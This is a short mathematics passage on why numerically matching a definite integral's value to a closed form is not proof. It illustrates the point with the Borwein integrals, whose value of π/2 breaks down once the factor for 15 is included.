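The answer to a definite integral is a single number, so it can't be checked by differentiating. A solver with a computer can calculate the integral in question 17 as 0.886227 and notice that √π/2 has the same first six decimals, without ever thinking of the reflection. Such a guess is usually right. If the solver compares the number with a thousand wrong expressions whose values are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that any of them agrees to within half a millionth is about 0.1%.

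Even a step that is usually safe needs proof. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3), and then by the corresponding factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, leaves the value unchanged. Including the factor for 15 lowers it by about 0.00000000002. David and Jonathan Borwein showed in 2001 that the value stays at π/2 only as long as the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … does not exceed 1, and adding 1/15 takes the sum past that limit. A solver who assumed that the pattern continued would get this last integral wrong, and checking the answer to ten decimal places would not reveal the error.
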